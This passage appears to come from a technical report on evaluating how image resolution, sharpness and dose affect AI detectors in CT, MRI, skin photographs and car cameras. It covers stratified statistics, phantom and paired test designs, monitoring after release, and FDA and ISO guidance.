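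Each group also needs a measure of sharpness, such as the distance over which brightness rises from 10% to 90% across a straight edge. Suitable edges include those of road signs and the boundary between skin and air.

Small groups give uncertain scores. If a detector finds a share *p* of *n* independent objects, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 5% of pedestrians are distant, a test with 1,000 pedestrians has 50 distant ones, and a recall of 50% on them has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 384 distant pedestrians. A developer who collects pedestrians at random would need about 7,700 in total to get that many, so searching the recordings for distant pedestrians takes less work.

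Video frames make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose the 384 examples come from about 19 people, with 20 frames each, and results from frames of the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The examples then carry as much information as about 37 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 16 percentage points.

Dividing the images by several measures at once soon leaves too few in each group. For example, four sizes, three levels of sharpness and two lighting conditions make 24 groups. A developer can instead fit a curve that relates the chance of detection to pixel height, sharpness and light, and use the groups to check the fit.

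A carmaker can also weight the scores by how often each group appears in actual use. If 20% of the pedestrians on a motorway route are distant, the example detector's overall recall there is 82%, not 88%.

Stratified scores show where a model fails but not always why. A hospital may, for example, reserve thin slices for patients with a suspected tumour. Finding the cause requires a test that changes the imaging and keeps as much else as possible the same:

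| Design | What stays the same | What can change along with resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Paired acquisition | Patient, slide or scene | Noise, colour and contrast; position, if time passes between the images |
| Phantom | An artificial object with known contents | Noise and image processing |
| Leave-one-scanner-out | Hospital and training method | Protocol, patients and number of training images |
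| External hospital | The model | Scanner, settings, patients, disease and labels |
| Repeated photographs | Lesion and visit | Distance, angle, focus and light |
| Test track | Dummy, route and speed | Light, weather and braking |
| Camera-in-the-loop rig | The scene on the screen | Blur, flicker and limited brightness from the screen |

### Paired images

CT provides the most closely matched image pairs because both images can come from one set of measurements. This avoids the extra radiation of a second scan and any differences caused by the patient moving or breathing between scans.

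Paired comparisons also require fewer cases. Suppose a detector finds 174 of 200 nodules in thin slices and 158 in thick slices from the same patients, with 18 found only in the thin slices and 2 only in the thick ones. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the thin and thick slices came from different patients, the same precision would require about 600 nodules in each group.

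Two machines that scan the same slide or patient can differ in noise, colour and contrast as well as resolution. A researcher can separate these effects by blurring the sharper image until its MTF matches that of the other, then running the model again. Blurring also removes noise, which the researcher may need to add back. If the difference in accuracy disappears, lost detail probably caused it. If a gap remains, noise, colour or contrast is a more likely cause.

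### Phantoms and the difference between dose and resolution

In *Impact of CT dose on AI performance*, Martín Asiain, Amirian and colleagues (2026) scanned a 3D-printed phantom, an artificial object imaged in place of a patient. It imitates a liver with two cysts, a hemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and a metastasis (a tumour that has spread from another organ). They scanned it on 13 scanners from four manufacturers at five radiation doses, from 1 to 14 mGy, and repeated nearly every scan ten times.

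The team compared four ways of turning an image region into features. PyRadiomics calculates 86 hand-designed measurements of brightness and texture, an approach called radiomics. The other three are neural networks that had learned from other CT scans:

| Method | CT scans in pretraining | Feature stability (ICC) | Identifying the dose, % | Identifying organs in patients, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
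| PyRadiomics | none | 0.84 | 52 | 92.1 |
| Small convolutional network | 60 | 0.84 | 59 | 94.1 |
| SwinUNETR, a transformer | 5,050 | 0.95 | 38 | 81.8 |
| CT-FM, a foundation model | 148,000 | 0.93 | 65 | 96.5 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is close to 1 when a feature ranks and spaces the regions in the same way at every dose. It did not predict how well the features worked when the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the four tissue types at one dose and tested it at the others. Accuracy stayed almost perfect at every combination of doses with the small network and CT-FM, but fell noticeably with PyRadiomics and SwinUNETR, especially when training used 14 mGy and testing used 1 mGy.

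The type of ICC helps explain this. The formula is

ICC = (MSB − MSE) / MSB

In the standard definition, MSB measures variation between regions, and MSE measures the variation that remains after removing each region's average and each dose's average. The ICC therefore doesn't change if a dose shifts a feature equally in every region, although that shift could mislead a classifier. This version of the ICC also measures the reliability of a feature's average over all five doses, whereas a patient's scan has only one dose. A feature with an ICC of 0.84 by this formula would have an ICC of only about 0.51 at a single dose.

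Martín Asiain and colleagues suggest that CT-FM is robust because it was trained on so many varied scans. But the small network did about as well in the dose test after training on only 60 scans. The organ test favours CT-FM, but the patients' scans had no dose records, so that test cannot confirm robustness to dose. The phantom task was also easy, since every image of a metastasis showed the same one.

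Dose mainly changes noise. The team kept slices 2 mm thick and pixels 0.684 mm wide, resampling the scans that differed, so the results provide little evidence about thicker slices. Dose can still affect resolution, because iterative reconstruction, which the team used for half of the main comparison, can smooth noisy scans more strongly and blur faint edges. Martín Asiain and colleagues cite an experiment by Meyer and colleagues that varied both dose and reconstruction settings on one scanner. Only 11% of the radiomic features stayed consistent across all settings, and slice thickness had the largest influence.

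*Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* describes a phantom test that varied resolution and kept the dose fixed. The researchers scanned 15 artificial nodules with 13 combinations of slice thickness, spacing, kernel, reconstruction method and field of view. They repeated each combination four times, moving the phantom slightly between scans. Nodule size and kernel affected the average volume error most, while slice thickness and spacing mainly affected how much repeated measurements varied.

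For solid nodules of at least 5 mm, the standard deviation of the volume error was generally below 2%. For 3 mm nodules, it ranged from 1.2% to 14.9% depending on the settings. The difference between two measurements of an unchanged nodule should stay within 1.96 × √2 standard deviations 95% of the time. This limit is about 6% for the larger nodules but 41% for a 3 mm nodule at the worst settings, so a doctor could mistake measurement error for growth.

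The tool expands a region outwards from a chosen point and is not a neural network, so a network's errors could differ. The researchers also chose its brightness thresholds on the same phantom scans they used to evaluate it, so the results may be optimistic.

Phantoms also lack the variety of real patients. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* describes a test of an AI detector on a chest phantom with round nodules of four sizes and two densities. The researchers scanned the phantom three times at each of six combinations of X-ray voltage and current. The 18 scans can show the effect of noise precisely, but they all contain the same nodules, and real tumours are often irregular or touch a vessel.

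### Unseen scanners and hospitals

In a leave-one-scanner-out test, researchers train a model on images from all scanners except one, test it on images from the omitted scanner, and repeat this for each scanner. In *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI*, Hindsholm, Andersen and colleagues (2023) did this with seven scanners at a Copenhagen hospital, using a convolutional network that outlines the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis. Omitting a scanner from training caused no statistically significant drop in performance on that scanner's images.

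This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each scanner had only about 15 test patients. Dice scores had a standard deviation of 11 points between patients. If the statistical test treated the two models' scores as independent, the difference had a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test could easily have missed a 5-point loss. To show that a model is robust, researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then check that the measured loss plus its margin of error stays below that limit. Comparing the two models' scores on each patient would reduce the margin of error.

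Some scanners recorded the main image as separate slices (2D) and others as a continuous volume (3D), which usually has thinner slices. The training set contained both types whichever scanner the team left out, so the model was always tested on a type it had seen in training. Leaving out all the 3D scans would have been a harder test of how well the model handles a change in resolution.

Evaluating an older model, HD-MS-Lesions, came closer to that test because the model had learned only from 2D versions of the main image. It found 40% of the lesions in the Copenhagen test patients, while the new model found 70%. The older model's Dice score was 57%, compared with 88% on its developers' own test images. But it also scored 57% on the 2D scans alone, so unfamiliar 3D scans cannot explain the drop.

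Differences in labelling may explain part of it. The new model scored 82% on its validation patients and 68% on its test patients, although both sets came from the same seven scanners. People corrected a preliminary model's outlines to label the validation set, while a specialist outlined the test set by hand. Hindsholm and colleagues attribute some of the 14-point gap to this difference. A hospital that outlines lesions differently could therefore mistake a difference in labels for a scanner effect.

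The team credits the model's robustness to its large and varied training set, but their experiments give clearer evidence for size than for variety. Performance rose sharply when the training set grew from 57 to 115 patients and only slightly after that. With about 57 patients, training on images from a single scanner gave slightly better results than training on images from all seven.

Testing a model at an external hospital shows the combined effect of all the differences between hospitals. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review of radiology models in which 81% of external tests found lower performance, and the AUC fell by at least 0.10 in about a quarter. These figures do not show how much resolution contributed.

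Researchers can learn more from an external test by comparing similar scans from the original and new hospitals. If a model does worse at the new hospital even on 1 mm slices made with a reconstruction kernel it saw in training, thicker slices are not the only cause. Having the same specialists label cases from both hospitals would reduce the effect of differences in labelling.

### Repeated photographs of the same lesion

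Taking several photographs of a skin lesion during one visit keeps the patient and the disease the same. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, tested convolutional networks that distinguished melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists did. One network classified 24 of 79 lesions (30%) as melanoma in one photograph and harmless in another. The photographs could differ in angle, magnification and use of a dermatoscope, so the test does not isolate the effect of resolution.

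The researchers also rotated and flipped single photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. These alterations changed the network's answer for 16 of 101 lesions (16%), even though its training had included the same kinds of alteration. They did not test the effect of blur or resolution. The 16% is not directly comparable with the 30%, because the two tests used different sets of lesions and different numbers of comparisons.

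Most alterations had little effect on the predicted probability of melanoma, with a median change of 1.4 percentage points across three datasets. But the network classified an image as melanoma whenever the probability exceeded 20.9%, so a change from 20% to 22% was enough to change the classification. AUC can hide these changes, as it can hide changes in scores between pathology scanners.

To test the effect of resolution, a clinic could photograph each lesion at 10, 20 and 30 cm with the same phone, angle and lighting, then crop the pictures to the lesion so that they differ mainly in detail. It should take two photographs at each distance, because some of the model's answers may change even when the distance does not.

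### Test tracks and camera rigs

On a test track, engineers can repeat the same approach to a dummy pedestrian with a different windscreen, lens or input size. The car's final speed depends on the radar, software and brakes as well as the camera. To find a resolution problem, engineers therefore need to record the distance at which the camera first detects the dummy, and the height in pixels and sharpness of the dummy's image.

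A track test with only a few runs can't show that a car's failure rate is low. If a car stops for a dummy in all 10 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to that dummy in those conditions.

A camera-in-the-loop rig, which points a real camera at a screen showing a simulated drive, is faster and lets engineers repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times. The screen needs at least twice as many pixels in each direction as the part of the camera's image it fills, or its pixel grid may limit the detail and cause false patterns. If it fills the full width of a 1,920-pixel image, it must be at least 3,840 pixels wide. The camera may also need an extra lens to make the nearby screen appear distant, and ordinary screens cannot match the brightness of the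 sun or oncoming headlamps.

Some rigs send recorded images directly to the car's computer. These rigs can test the resizing software and the network, but they bypass the lens and sensor, so they won't reveal a badly focused camera unless engineers add its blur to the recordings.

### Monitoring after release

No test before release can cover every scanner upgrade or replacement windscreen, but a hospital can record the slice thickness, pixel spacing, kernel, scanner model and software version of every CT scan that a model receives. For tissue slides, the useful details to record are microns per pixel, scanner and compression. A car can store exposure time, focal length in pixels, input size and the pixel height of each detected object.

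These records do not always show blur. A CT kernel's name can stay the same when the texture changes, as Soliman's test object showed, and a car's settings do not change when its windscreen is damaged. Software can also estimate sharpness from the images, but a simple count of strong edges is low for both a blurred camera and an empty road, and noise can make a blurred image appear detailed. It is more reliable to measure the width of similar edges, such as those of road signs at a known distance. A hospital can do the same with regular scans of a test object.

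Measuring image properties such as slice thickness can reveal a shift long before doctors confirm the diagnoses. Suppose 8% of the scans in a model's validation set had slices thicker than 3 mm. Among 200 new scans, a hospital would expect about 16 with slices that thick, and 28 or more would be unlikely by chance. If there are 40, the hospital should check whether a scanner or protocol has changed.

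A clear shift may cause little harm. If the model finds 91% of nodules in thin slices and 80% in thick ones, and nodules are equally common in both, increasing the share of thick slices from 8% to 20% lowers average sensitivity from 90.1% to 88.8%. This estimate requires separate scores for thin and thick slices from before release. It also assumes that performance within each group hasn't changed, but a new kernel or scanner could change it.

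The model's confidence is a poor substitute for labels when measuring accuracy. On one set of ordinary clinic photographs, Young and colleagues expected an accuracy of 90.7% from the calibrated network's confidence but measured 77.2%. A sudden change in the share of positive results is another useful warning, although it could also mean the clinic has started to see different patients.

After a warning, doctors can review a small random sample of the new images and compare the model's errors with those in the validation set. The sample should include images the model labeled normal, because reviewing only its alarms would not reveal missed disease. In a car, later video frames can supply some labels. Once a pedestrian is close and clearly visible, software can trace them back through earlier frames and check when the detector first found them. This method misses people the car never approaches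 or detects.

### What regulators and technical standards ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. In January 2025, it published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its guidance on what manufacturers should submit for approval. The draft recommends reporting performance separately by patient characteristics, site and data collection equipment. It also recommends that manufacturers describe the imaging and reconstruction protocols behind their data and generally test on data from sites that supplied no training data. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* adds that manufacturers should plan the subgroup analysis in advance.

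Following these recommendations would reveal many resolution problems, but the list of subgroups omits slice thickness, pixel spacing and sharpness. Grouping results by equipment only partly makes up for this. All the scans in Mao and colleagues' kernel comparison came from one scanner model, so grouping the results by scanner model would have hidden the kernel's effect.

The draft also recommends that the product's labelling list compatible scanners or their specifications and, where applicable, acceptable acquisition protocols. A manufacturer could list the slice thicknesses and kernels for which it has evidence. If safe use depends on monitoring by the hospital, the labelling should explain how to do it.

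The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA has been slow to publish the final version. It put the document on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as documents to be published "as resources permit". In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned to issue it.

A separate final document, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer plans before approval. Such a plan could include retraining a model for a new kernel and the tests the model must pass afterwards. The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

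Guidelines for scientific papers address some of the same points. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, 13 of 16 guidelines cover external or independent testing and 12 cover image preparation. A paper could follow these guidelines and still report only one average score across all slice thicknesses.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but cannot handle the situation, such as a camera that cannot resolve a distant child. It calls for manufacturers to identify and test the conditions that trigger these failures. ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety work to AI components, including their training data and their monitoring in use. Both set out a process but let manufacturers choose the test groups, so neither prescribes a detection rate for each level of effective resolution.

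The IEEE P2020 project produced a standard for measuring the image quality of car cameras, including sharpness, noise and flicker. These measurements could define the groups in a stratified test, but they do not include the detector's errors. By contrast, the US emergency braking rule tests whether the whole car avoids a crash, but does not require measuring how many pixels the pedestrian covered.

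In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving system after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency is assessing, among other things, whether the system can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. Fog and glare mainly lower contrast, so testing the system in reduced visibility would not by itself show how it handles a small or blurred pedestrian on a clear day.
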